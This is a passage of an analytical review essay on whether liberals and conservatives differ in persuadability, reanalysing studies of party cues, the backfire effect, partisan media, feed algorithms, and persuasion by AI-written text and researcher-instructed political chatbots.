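Party loyalty may matter only when people know where their leaders stand. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. If loyalty makes people dismiss arguments, the message should have persuaded these participants less.

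Learning the leader's position changed people's opinions, but the argument had roughly the same effect whether or not they knew that position. David Rand, summarizing the results for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, wrote that partisans treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and different kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024) and reached the same result.

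The experiment tests the interaction between leaders' positions and arguments, so it doesn't directly compare Republicans with Democrats. It does weaken one explanation for a difference between them, that voters on one side stop listening to arguments once their leader has taken a position. However, real leaders usually have help from partisan media, which supply reasons and talking points along with the leader's position. Participants in the experiment saw none of these.

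### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For most of the 2010s, the best-known evidence that conservatives respond differently was the *backfire effect*, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) described experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion.

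The correction appeared to backfire among conservatives. Without it, 32% of them agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons and then hidden or destroyed them, compared with 64% who agreed after reading it. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler reported that the correction's effect varied significantly with ideology (interaction test, p < 0.01). But there were only 33 conservatives. If they were split evenly between the two versions of the article, the increase amounts to about five people.

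The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students. A correction to Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue also backfired. Conservatives' agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67%, and the interaction was again significant. In a new version of the Iraq experiment, however, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons, and the interaction was significant in the opposite direction. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might have come to care less about the war, or that a simpler question had left less room for argument.

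Another experiment tested whether a correction would also backfire among liberals. Participants read a correction of the claim by John Kerry and John Edwards, the Democratic candidates in 2004, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction worked on moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. It didn't backfire, and the difference in its effect by ideology was not statistically significant (p < 0.14).

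Every backfire in these experiments came from conservatives, and Nyhan and Reifler noted that this might support the idea that conservatives are more dogmatic. But they added that conservatives were defending a president in office while liberals were defending a losing ticket, and that the stem cell claim may have mattered less to liberals than the war and the tax cuts did to conservatives. With so few corrections tested, differences between the topics could easily explain why only conservatives backfired. Distrust of the source seems a less likely cause, because the spring articles carried the name of either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the name made no detectable difference.

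Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the backfire effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They corrected misleading statements by politicians of both parties and found no correction that backfired. An earlier version, which Poynter (2016) reported on, covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. It disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply.

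The effect of a correction depended slightly on whether the reader and the politician shared an ideology. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes results showing that corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. These percentages measure how often an effect was detectable, which depends on the size of each group as well as on how far its members moved. They are strong evidence against widespread backfire among conservatives but only rough evidence that liberals and conservatives moved equally far.

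Nyhan has since accepted that the backfire effect is extremely rare. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counts two backfires among the original five experiments and describes later experiments, some of them with Wood and Porter, that found none. In one of these later experiments, correcting a statement by Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among both his supporters and his opponents. Nyhan argues that false beliefs survive because corrections seldom reach the people who need them and soon wear off, while politicians and partisan media keep repeating the false claims. For example, belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had fallen back by 2012.

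### A month of the other side on Twitter

As survey experiments were finding less evidence of backfire, a field experiment seemed to find it again. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted conservative politicians and opinion leaders for Democrats, and liberal ones for Republicans.

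Being assigned to the liberal bot moved Republicans 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, according to the passage Nieman Lab quotes from the paper. Bail and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.60 points for those who fully complied with the instructions. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant.

Inverse reported that the experiment began with 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, and Salon's *Exposure to opposing views on Twitter might actually increase polarization* (2018) gives the final numbers as 691 and 529. About 23% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans therefore dropped out. If the Republicans who found the liberal bot most persuasive, or most annoying, were also the most likely to leave, the estimate based on those who stayed would be biased.

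This contrast in significance doesn't establish that the parties differ. If the Republican estimate of 0.12 was three times its standard error and the Democratic estimate was equally precise, each would have a standard error of 0.04, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.057. Democrats also moved away from the messages they saw, so the difference would be less than 0.12 and at best close to the conventional threshold for significance. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the liberal bot moved Republicans away from its messages, and weaker evidence that Republicans reacted differently from Democrats.

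Each party also saw only the other side's messages, which is the gap described in the first section, so the liberal bot may simply have been more irritating than the conservative one. An experiment on Facebook avoided this by randomly offering people subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whatever their own politics. About half accepted at least one, and they then visited the outlets' websites even when the slant didn't match their views. Seeing news from the other side for two months made people less hostile to the opposing party. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the two experiments and points out that people saw news outlets on Facebook but opinion leaders on Twitter.

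### Cable news

Television is a stronger treatment than a bot because people watch it for hours and over years. In 2017 the economists Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu published a natural experiment on American cable news. Cable companies give Fox News different channel numbers in different areas, and people watch a channel slightly more when its number is low. The number has little to do with local politics, so Martin and Yurukoglu could use it to separate Fox's effect on its viewers from conservatives' tendency to choose Fox.

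When a better channel position led viewers to watch an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week, the Republican share of their vote rose by 0.3 percentage points. Martin and Yurukoglu then modelled how people choose channels and how watching changes their views. They estimated that Fox was substantially better at influencing Democrats than its liberal rival MSNBC was at influencing Republicans.

This compares the effect of right-slanted news on liberals with that of left-slanted news on conservatives, so the difference could come from either the channels or their viewers. Fox may have had better programmes. It may also have attracted more people from the other side who were open to changing their minds. The estimates describe people whose viewing depends on a channel's number, who are unlikely to have strong loyalties. If Fox's casual viewers had weaker party ties than MSNBC's, Fox would have looked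 more persuasive even if the two channels' programmes were equally effective. The comparison also comes from a model, not from a test of whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently to the same programme.

In an experiment with 763 regular Fox viewers, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. Most of these viewers were strong partisans, but watching CNN changed their factual beliefs and some of their attitudes, especially on subjects that CNN covered heavily and Fox did not, such as the pandemic. The effects largely faded after the payments stopped and most of the viewers returned to their old viewing habits.

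A month of CNN moved conservatives toward the other side's view, while a month of liberal tweets apparently moved Republicans away from it. Broockman and Kalla did not pay CNN viewers to watch Fox, so their experiment can't show whether conservatives are more or less persuadable than liberals. But their result makes it hard to attribute the Twitter finding to a general conservative resistance to opposing news.

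### Feed algorithms

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a randomized experiment with 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 presidential election. Researchers cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side but did not measurably change on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme their ideology was and what they thought of the candidates. The estimates were precise, so the study is better evidence of little or no effect than a small experiment with the same result would be.

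In a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to see either the feed chosen by the platform's algorithm or posts in chronological order. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held more conservative views on several issues, such as the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The experiment had no left-leaning algorithm for comparison, so it can't show whether right-slanted feeds are more persuasive than left-slanted ones.

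Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days so that posts expressing hostility to political opponents appeared either more or less often. This changed how warmly people felt toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. However, they measured feelings about a party rather than opinions about policy, and an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference.

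### Why survey and media studies disagree

Survey experiments give everyone the message, which makes them a good way to compare how people respond to the same text, but many of those people would never have read it in ordinary life. Five political scientists discussed this limitation of *Persuasion in Parallel* in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). John Sides observed that public opinion outside experiments often does not move in parallel, and asked whether results from people who have to read a message should make anyone optimistic about persuasion. Andrew Little replied that the two findings need not conflict, because partisans may be seeing different information.

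Suppose, for example, that every political message moves every reader 1 point toward its own side and the effects last. Liberals who see eight left-slanted messages and two right-slanted ones end up 6 points further left, and conservatives who see the reverse end up 6 points further right. The groups have moved 12 points apart although they respond identically to everything they read. If conservatives saw only right-slanted messages, they would move 10 points and look more persuadable than liberals, even though the groups differ only in their choice of news.

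Survey messages also tend to contain arguments and evidence, whereas media content mixes these with reminders of who is on which side. In his 2019 draft, Coppock imagines a liberal whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. His points about security make her slightly more willing to spend money on the border, but she likes the wall less than before because she now associates it with people whose views she finds offensive. Coppock calls the influence of this association a group cue and mostly leaves it out of his book. Tweets from the other party's politicians are full of group cues, which could explain why Bail and colleagues found that people moved away from the views they were shown, while Broockman and Kalla, using CNN, did not. Nobody has tested that explanation by varying the cues and the arguments separately in one such field experiment.

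The strength of the material is also harder to control in media studies. Researchers can test dozens of advertisements, but Fox News is a single outlet. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports that, among ordinary people, liberals' arguments came across as more persuasive than conservatives'. The study measured only how persuasive the arguments seemed, but if the difference carried over to attitudes, left-slanted texts would have an advantage even if liberal and conservative readers were equally easy to persuade.

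The media results are a further reason to look for an explanation first in the material and then in the readers. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic side, but the results for Fox and MSNBC go the other way, as do those for the Twitter bots, if the difference between the parties there is real. A fixed trait of conservatives could explain all these results only if it made them easier to persuade than liberals by chatbot but harder to persuade by television or tweet.

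## Experiments in which people read AI-written text

Fox News and MSNBC differ in much more than their politics, so it is hard to say how much of Fox's advantage came from its slant. Language models give researchers closer control, because a model can write several versions of a story with the same facts but different emphasis. Shu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Their evidence that AI text persuades liberals and conservatives differently is much weaker than it looks.

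### The history summaries

The 1,912 participants matched the American population on several demographic characteristics. Each read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 people stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, university students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some participants read Wikipedia's account of the events, and the others read one of three versions written by GPT-4o.

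For the default version, Shu and colleagues told the model only to act as a historian and teacher, so any slant was latent. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave the model political opinions drawn from survey data and had it write from that point of view. All three versions were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. Scores ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The table gives the effects relative to Wikipedia, where positive numbers mean more liberal opinions.

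| GPT-4o version | All readers | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.10 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Liberal framing | +0.21 | +0.205 | +0.177 | +0.190 |
| Conservative framing | −0.11 | not significant | not significant | −0.173 |

Shu and colleagues deliberately chose obscure events. In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), the senior author, Daniel Karell, said they would probably have found no effect if they had used the September 11 attacks, on which many people already have firm opinions. He had half expected to find no effect with the obscure events either. The experiment therefore shows how slanted text affects readers who know little about the subject, and its results may not apply to readers who know a lot.

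### How much precision the subgroups lose

In the first row of the table, the default summaries had a significant effect on readers as a whole but not on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. A text can't affect a whole sample without affecting some part of it, so at least one of these groups must have been affected even though its result wasn't significant.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the four versions had the same number of readers, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each combination of version and ideology would then have about 160 people. Suppose also that opinions in each combination had a standard deviation of 0.75, roughly the value implied by the effect sizes that Shu and colleagues report. The average opinion in each combination would have a standard error of 0.75/√160, or about 0.06. An effect is the difference between two such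 averages, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 0.084. Comparing the effects in two ideological groups multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to about 0.12.

These errors give the following minimum sizes for a significant result:

- 0.10 points for an effect on all readers
- 0.16 points for an effect on one ideological group
- 0.23 points for a difference between the effects on two groups

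The default summaries' effect of 0.10 just reaches the first threshold and is well below the second. Even if the summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by exactly 0.10 each, there would be a 47% chance that none of the three results was significant.

A claim that the groups responded differently has to meet the third threshold. If one group didn't respond at all, another would have to move by 0.23 points for the difference to be significant, and no effect in the table is that large.

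Likewise, if the conservative summaries had an average effect of −0.11 and an effect of −0.173 on conservatives, their effects on liberals and moderates must average about −0.08. This estimate may be off by a few hundredths because the pooled and subgroup figures aren't fully consistent (the pooled effect of the liberal summaries is slightly larger than all three subgroup effects). Conservatives therefore moved about 0.09 points further than everyone else, with a standard error of about 0.10 for the difference.

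The published pattern is what one should expect if ideology made no difference. If the conservative summaries moved everyone by 0.11, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect in exactly one of the three groups about 43% of the time, making one the most likely number. That group would be conservatives in a third of those cases.

The calculation is probably a little pessimistic. Ideology predicts people's opinions, so opinions should vary less within each group than across the whole sample. If the standard deviation within groups were 0.6, a difference of 0.19 would be enough. The real precision does seem better than the rough figure, because effects of 0.173 and 0.177 remained significant after Shu and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. But the smallest ideological group would have larger errors than the calculation assumes. A difference of 0.09 would still not be significant.

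It is also unclear whether the liberal summaries were more persuasive overall. Their effect was 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the conservative ones, but the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it isn't significant. Both effects depend on the same group of Wikipedia readers. If that group happened to score slightly low, the liberal summaries would look stronger and the conservative ones weaker.

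The comparison also depends on Wikipedia being neutral. The midpoint between the averages for the liberal and conservative versions is about 3.52, only 0.05 above the Wikipedia average. If a neutral account would have left readers at that midpoint, the two slants moved readers equally.

### What the Bayesian analysis adds

The Bayesian analysis that Shu and colleagues ran on their null results conflicts with all this, but its result depends on the range of possible effects it compares with "no effect". If the researchers allow for very large effects, a small observed effect will tend to count in favour of no effect, even when a small effect is real.

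The study found moderate support for all of the null results, and strong support for the conservative summaries having no effect on liberals. But the null results include the default summaries in all three groups. If those were all correct, the default summaries would have had no effect on anyone, which contradicts one of the main findings, that they had an effect overall. Either the overall effect was due to chance or at least one of the three groups did respond, so "moderate support" is weak evidence that any particular group was unaffected by the default summaries.

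The strong support for no effect on liberals deserves more weight. Even if liberals didn't move at all, the 0.173-point difference between them and conservatives, with a standard error of about 0.12, would still not be significant. Moderates would also have to have moved about 0.16 points to produce the average of 0.11. The conservative summaries would then have worked nearly as well on moderates as on conservatives, and the finding would be that liberals resisted them, not that only conservatives responded.

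### Whether GPT-4o wrote weaker conservative summaries

Further tests give some support to Shu and colleagues' suggestion that the conservative summaries were weaker because they went against GPT-4o's latent slant. The model's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, had a liberal framing even without an instruction to act as a historian. Karell concludes in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that GPT-4o probably produces conservative framing only when someone asks for it, while liberal framing can appear either way. Other systems may behave differently. AI web browsers, for example, mostly reduce the political slant of the news articles they summarize, according to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026).

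The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the results very well. Weak writing should be less persuasive to everybody, yet the conservative summaries moved conservatives almost as far (0.173) as the liberal summaries did (0.190). If conservatives were generous to summaries that favoured their own side, liberals should have been too, but the liberal summaries moved liberals hardly any further than they moved conservatives. A ceiling effect could have hidden some of that generosity, since liberals start closer to the liberal end of the scale. It couldn't explain why the conservative summaries failed to persuade liberals, who had the most room to move to the right.

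The choice of events is another possible cause. Both were left-wing protests, so the liberal version could present the protesters sympathetically while the conservative version had to find fault with them. Events such as a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march would reverse the roles. Researchers could also ask people to rate the quality of the summaries without knowing which instructions produced them, or have historians write both versions. No one has yet done this, so the weak-text explanation remains a reasonable guess, and the difference it tries to explain may not exist.

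### Policy messages

An experiment with much older models provides better statistical evidence of a difference between the parties. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from late 2022. In the first two, 3,219 Americans read a message in favour of banning smoking in public places or banning assault weapons, or one on an unrelated subject such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the persuasive messages, and ordinary people competing for a $100 bonus wrote the others. There were 50 AI messages and 50 human ones for each policy, so a single badly written message could hardly affect the result.

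The AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and for the weapons ban by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The human messages had similar effects of 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively.

Bai and colleagues then used an interaction test to check whether the effect changed along a scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The AI messages moved strong Republicans 5.2 points less than strong Democrats (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.2). The average effect across the two experiments was about 2.5 points. If the average participant was near the middle of the party scale, the messages moved strong Democrats by about 5 points and strong Republicans hardly at all.

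This is the right kind of test, and the result is clear, though the analysis was exploratory. The smoking experiment had larger effects and far more Democrats than Republicans (551 vs. 219), so combining it with the more balanced weapons experiment could exaggerate the role of party, but probably only slightly.

AI doesn't seem to be the cause of this difference. Human-written messages had a similar difference of 3.9 points, and the two estimates are too uncertain to tell apart. In the weapons experiment, 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, so distrust of AI can't explain why Republicans resisted those messages.

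However, the experiments only included messages in favour of a ban. Democrats are the main supporters of an assault weapons ban, while opinion on the smoking ban is less polarized. In the notation of the first section, the test estimates *b* − *a*, the effect of left-slanted text on conservatives minus its effect on liberals. That equals the reader gap plus the opposition gap. A negative result could mean that conservatives are harder to persuade in general, or that people of both parties respond better to arguments from their own side. Including messages against the bans could have distinguished these two explanations.

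Another of their results points toward the second possibility. The effect of the AI messages increased with people's prior support for the policy, by about 5 points from no support to full support. A ceiling effect would have produced the opposite pattern, and Bai and colleagues had already excluded people who were above 95 on the scale. But prior support can't be the whole explanation, because it made no difference to the effect of the human messages, which still worked better on Democrats.

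These results also differ from those of the history experiment, in which the liberal summaries moved conservatives almost as much as liberals. Most people probably already had an opinion on assault weapons, and very few had one on the Seattle General Strike. Republicans may have resisted a direct argument on a familiar dispute but not a slanted account of something they had never heard of. The experiments differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test this explanation.

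### Foreign propaganda

An earlier experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), found no clear political difference. In December 2021, the researchers tested GPT-3 on 8,221 Americans. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had the model write three new articles on each theme. Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

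Goldstein and colleagues found fairly consistent effects across social groups, with no substantial differences by party or ideology. But the average effect was 19 percentage points, so effects that differed by 2 or 3 points between the parties would still look consistent. That difference would be as large as the entire effect of Bai and colleagues' messages, although the two experiments measured opinions differently.

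The articles also did not clearly touch on disputes between the American parties. Most accused the United States or its allies of wrongdoing abroad, such as inventing reports of a chemical attack in Syria. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Participants mainly had to decide whether to believe a claim they had probably never heard before, and members of one party had little reason to resist it more than members of the other.

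The experiment is more useful as evidence that AI-written articles can vary in quality even when the instructions are the same. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each theme. Two of the three on the border wall persuaded significantly fewer people than the original did, and two of the 18 articles didn't make the claim they were supposed to make. Newer models are more reliable, but one poor article can still distort a comparison that uses only a few on each side.

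### Search summaries and autocomplete

Many people now see AI-written text at the top of their search results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone saw the same kind of mixed results, some about benefits and some about harms. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information, so the experiment tested only the effect of selection and emphasis.

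On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. The harm summaries also reduced people's intentions to consume the product by 0.35 points, while the benefit summaries increased them by 0.15 points, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between these two effects on intentions (p = 0.27), and did not conclude that only the harm summaries worked.

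Xu and colleagues examined how familiarity with the issue and trust in AI changed the effects, but not how party did, although their sample matched the American population on party. The benefit summaries' effect on attitudes was about 0.25 points larger for each extra point of trust on a six-point scale. A difference in trust between the parties could therefore make the summaries more persuasive to one party than the other. However, participants rated their trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their ratings.

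Autocomplete shows people the AI's words while they write their own. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without help. Opinions were also closer to the AI's position among people who accepted none of the suggestions, who made up about 30% of the group according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

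Other participants read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. Experiments in which people only read may therefore underestimate how much biased AI text influences people who write with it. Few participants noticed the influence. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

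The second experiment used both liberal and conservative suggestions, but it can't show which were more persuasive because the direction of the bias depended on the topic. People wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. On the death penalty, for example, the AI argued for abolition. Any difference between the effects of liberal and conservative suggestions could therefore be due to the topics. The reported shifts are averages over all participants, so they also don't show whether one party moved more than the other.

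In that experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which would make such a comparison easier. Researchers can use those answers, which the AI's suggestions couldn't have affected, to separate participants who opposed the AI's position from those who already agreed with it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that warning participants about the bias made no difference to the shift. The warning that worked in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was about bias against people's own party, and a more general warning may not give either side the same reason to resist.

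### What a single reading can measure

All of these experiments measured effects soon after a short exposure. The effects of AI text could fade as quickly as those of Coppock's human-written messages. Karell told Dolan that small effects could also add up over many uses of a chatbot, but said that researchers still have to test this. An experiment with one reading can't show whether liberals and conservatives forget at different rates, or whether one side would stop using a system that keeps disagreeing with it.

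One advantage of a single fixed text is that liberals and conservatives read the same words, so a real difference in how far their views move has to come from the readers, at least for that text. Researchers can then add more texts and topics to find out whether the difference is general. Conversations with a chatbot lack this advantage because the chatbot adapts its answers to each person.

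## Experiments in which people talk with a political chatbot

Unlike a fixed message, a chatbot can answer the objections a person raises. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

This flexibility also makes the results harder to interpret. A liberal and a conservative who talk with the same bot read different words, so if one of them changes their views more, the bot may just have argued better in that conversation. Deliberate tailoring seems to add little. When Hackenburg and colleagues tailored the models to each person, using initial opinions and in some versions party and ideology, the persuasive effect rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. But bots also respond to what people type,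 and Democrats and Republicans may raise different objections.

A bigger problem is that in several of these experiments the bot argues only against the participant's view. These experiments therefore don't measure two of the four effects needed to separate differences between texts from differences between readers.

### Liberal and conservative bots for both parties

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured all four. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral bot, without telling them that it might be biased. All three bots were GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. Because GPT-3.5 is an older model, the experiment provides little evidence of how persuasive current models are, but its design is still useful.

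Participants discussed two obscure topics. One was a policy that conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage (which is harder to end in divorce) or American unilateralism in foreign affairs. The other was a policy that liberals usually support, either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. They rated each policy on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

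The table shows how far each bot moved people toward its own side, compared with members of the same party who talked with the neutral bot. The numbers are log-odds coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.98 means that the bot multiplied the odds of a larger shift toward its side by about 2.7.

| Topic and bot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, liberal bot | 0.85 | 0.79 |
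| Conservative topic, conservative bot | 0.98 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberal topic, liberal bot | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Liberal topic, conservative bot | 1.44 | 1.42 |

On the conservative topic, the conservative bot shifted Democrats' views but had no clear effect on Republicans (p = 0.58). Fisher and colleagues think this was probably a ceiling effect, because Republicans already agreed with the bot. This explanation is plausible for covenant marriage but less obviously right for unilateralism, on which few people have firm views.

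The researchers analysed each party in a separate model, so they didn't test whether the parties differed. In a rough test using their published figures, the conservative bot's effects on Democrats and Republicans differ by 0.79, with a standard error of about 0.50. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. The coefficients from the two models also aren't on a common scale, because a log-odds coefficient measures a shift relative to how much people's answers vary for other reasons. The same shift gives a smaller coefficient in a party whose answers vary more.

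With those cautions, the four effects on the conservative topic give a reader gap of −0.43, meaning Republicans moved less than Democrats overall. The direction gap is 0.24 in favour of the liberal bot, and the opposition gap is 0.37. Each gap is less than twice its standard error.

On the liberal topic, the neutral bot moved people in both parties toward more liberal opinions, so the liberal bot appeared to have no effect. Fisher and colleagues also call this a ceiling effect, but the same result could occur even if people weren't near the end of the scale. A plain description of a wildlife law may already contain the best arguments for it, leaving the liberal bot with nothing to add.

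A slanted "neutral" bot distorts the direction gap but not the reader gap. Suppose it moves everyone to the left by an amount *n*. The liberal bot's measured effect will then be too small by *n* and the conservative bot's too large by *n*, which lowers the direction gap by 2*n*. Within each party, though, the two errors cancel when we add the effects, because the sum is the distance between the views of people who talked with the liberal bot and the views of people who talked with the conservative one.

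The measured direction gap on the liberal topic is −1.54, which makes the conservative bot look far more persuasive. But the true gap would be zero if the neutral bot had moved everyone left by 0.77. The reader gap is only −0.11 and doesn't depend on that assumption. As far as such a small experiment can show, Democrats and Republicans responded to the two slanted bots in much the same way.

In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the bot and then revised it. Democrats who talked with the conservative bot moved 8.4% of the budget out of education and welfare, the two areas that liberals tend to favour. Republicans who talked with the liberal bot moved 8.4% into them.

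The effects on opposed participants were therefore equal, so the direction gap and the reader gap must add up to about zero. Both could be zero, or they could have opposite signs and cancel out. These figures are changes from people's own first drafts and are not adjusted for the neutral bot's effect.

Knowledge of AI might also make the parties respond differently. About a third of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. On the conservative topic, Democrats who said this were less influenced by the biased bots. If the same is true of Republicans, they might resist bots slightly more than Democrats do, for a reason unrelated to conservatism.

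### Bots that argue against the user

Chen and colleagues tested much newer models on about 20 times as many people, but in their November experiment every bot argued against the participant's own view. As the first section showed, this design gives only the sum of the direction gap and the reader gap, and a larger sample can't separate them.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the effect of arguing for the policy and the second is the effect of arguing against it. The "both policies" column counts people who switched between supporting and not supporting the policy. The other two columns show average movement on the full five-point scale.

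| Model | Both policies, percentage points | In-state tuition, scale points | $15 minimum wage, scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 11.8 | 0.96 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 / 11.9 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 / 9.5 | 0.76 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 / 7.9 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.56 |

Measured by the number of supporters, the advantage of arguing for the policies is 9 percentage points for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, 11 for Gemini 3 and 14 for Claude.

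The difference is much less certain on the full scale. When Chen and colleagues combined the two policies, each model still had a larger effect arguing for them than against them, but by only 0.08 to 0.23 scale points. The standard errors of those differences are between 0.17 and 0.37, so none is close to statistically significant.

The combined estimates are imprecise because the two policies gave opposite results. On tuition for illegal immigrants, every model was more persuasive when it argued for the policy. On the minimum wage, every model was more persuasive when it argued against the increase, moving people an average of 0.64 of a point, compared with 0.43 when it argued in favor. This minimum wage difference is statistically significant for Claude and Grok but not for GPT-5 or Gemini. For all four models, the gap on tuition differs from the gap on the minimum wage by at least three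 standard errors.

This reversal does not appear in the count of supporters, by which the bots did about 3 percentage points better on average when arguing for the minimum wage increase than against it. A supporter who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" has moved a full point but still counts as a supporter. If many supporters began at "strongly agree", the bots could have weakened their support a good deal without changing which side they were on.

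These results help in judging the four explanations that Chen and colleagues offer.

The researchers first suggest that the models may be better at arguing for the Democratic position. The tuition results give this some support, since models from four companies, including Grok, showed the same gap. But on the minimum wage, the same models moved people further toward the Republican position than toward the Democratic one, so any general advantage in arguing for the Democratic side can't outweigh all other factors.

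Messages made by people showed a similar pattern. In another experiment in August 2025, with 12,988 participants, Chen and colleagues compared bots with a short human-made video in favour of in-state tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 points. From an earlier experiment, they estimated that a human-made advertisement against the minimum wage increase would have moved similar people by about 6 points. The bots' effects on the two issues were 20.3 and 13.6 points, a gap of about the same size. A slant in the models can't explain the gap between the videos, but with only one video on each side, one may just have been better.

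In the August experiment, the bots argued with participants regardless of their initial view, so the results don't depend on comparing opponents of one position with opponents of the other. On the five-point scale, bots arguing for in-state tuition moved people 0.57 points, and bots arguing against the minimum wage increase moved them 0.52 points. The effects were nearly equal, though each direction was tested on a different policy.

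How well a model argues for one side also depends on its instructions. In the November experiment, Claude's arguments against the minimum wage increase moved supporters 0.56 points when it was told only to persuade them and 0.82 points when it was told to rely on information. This 0.26-point difference is larger than the 0.23-point gap between Claude's effects when arguing for and against the increase.

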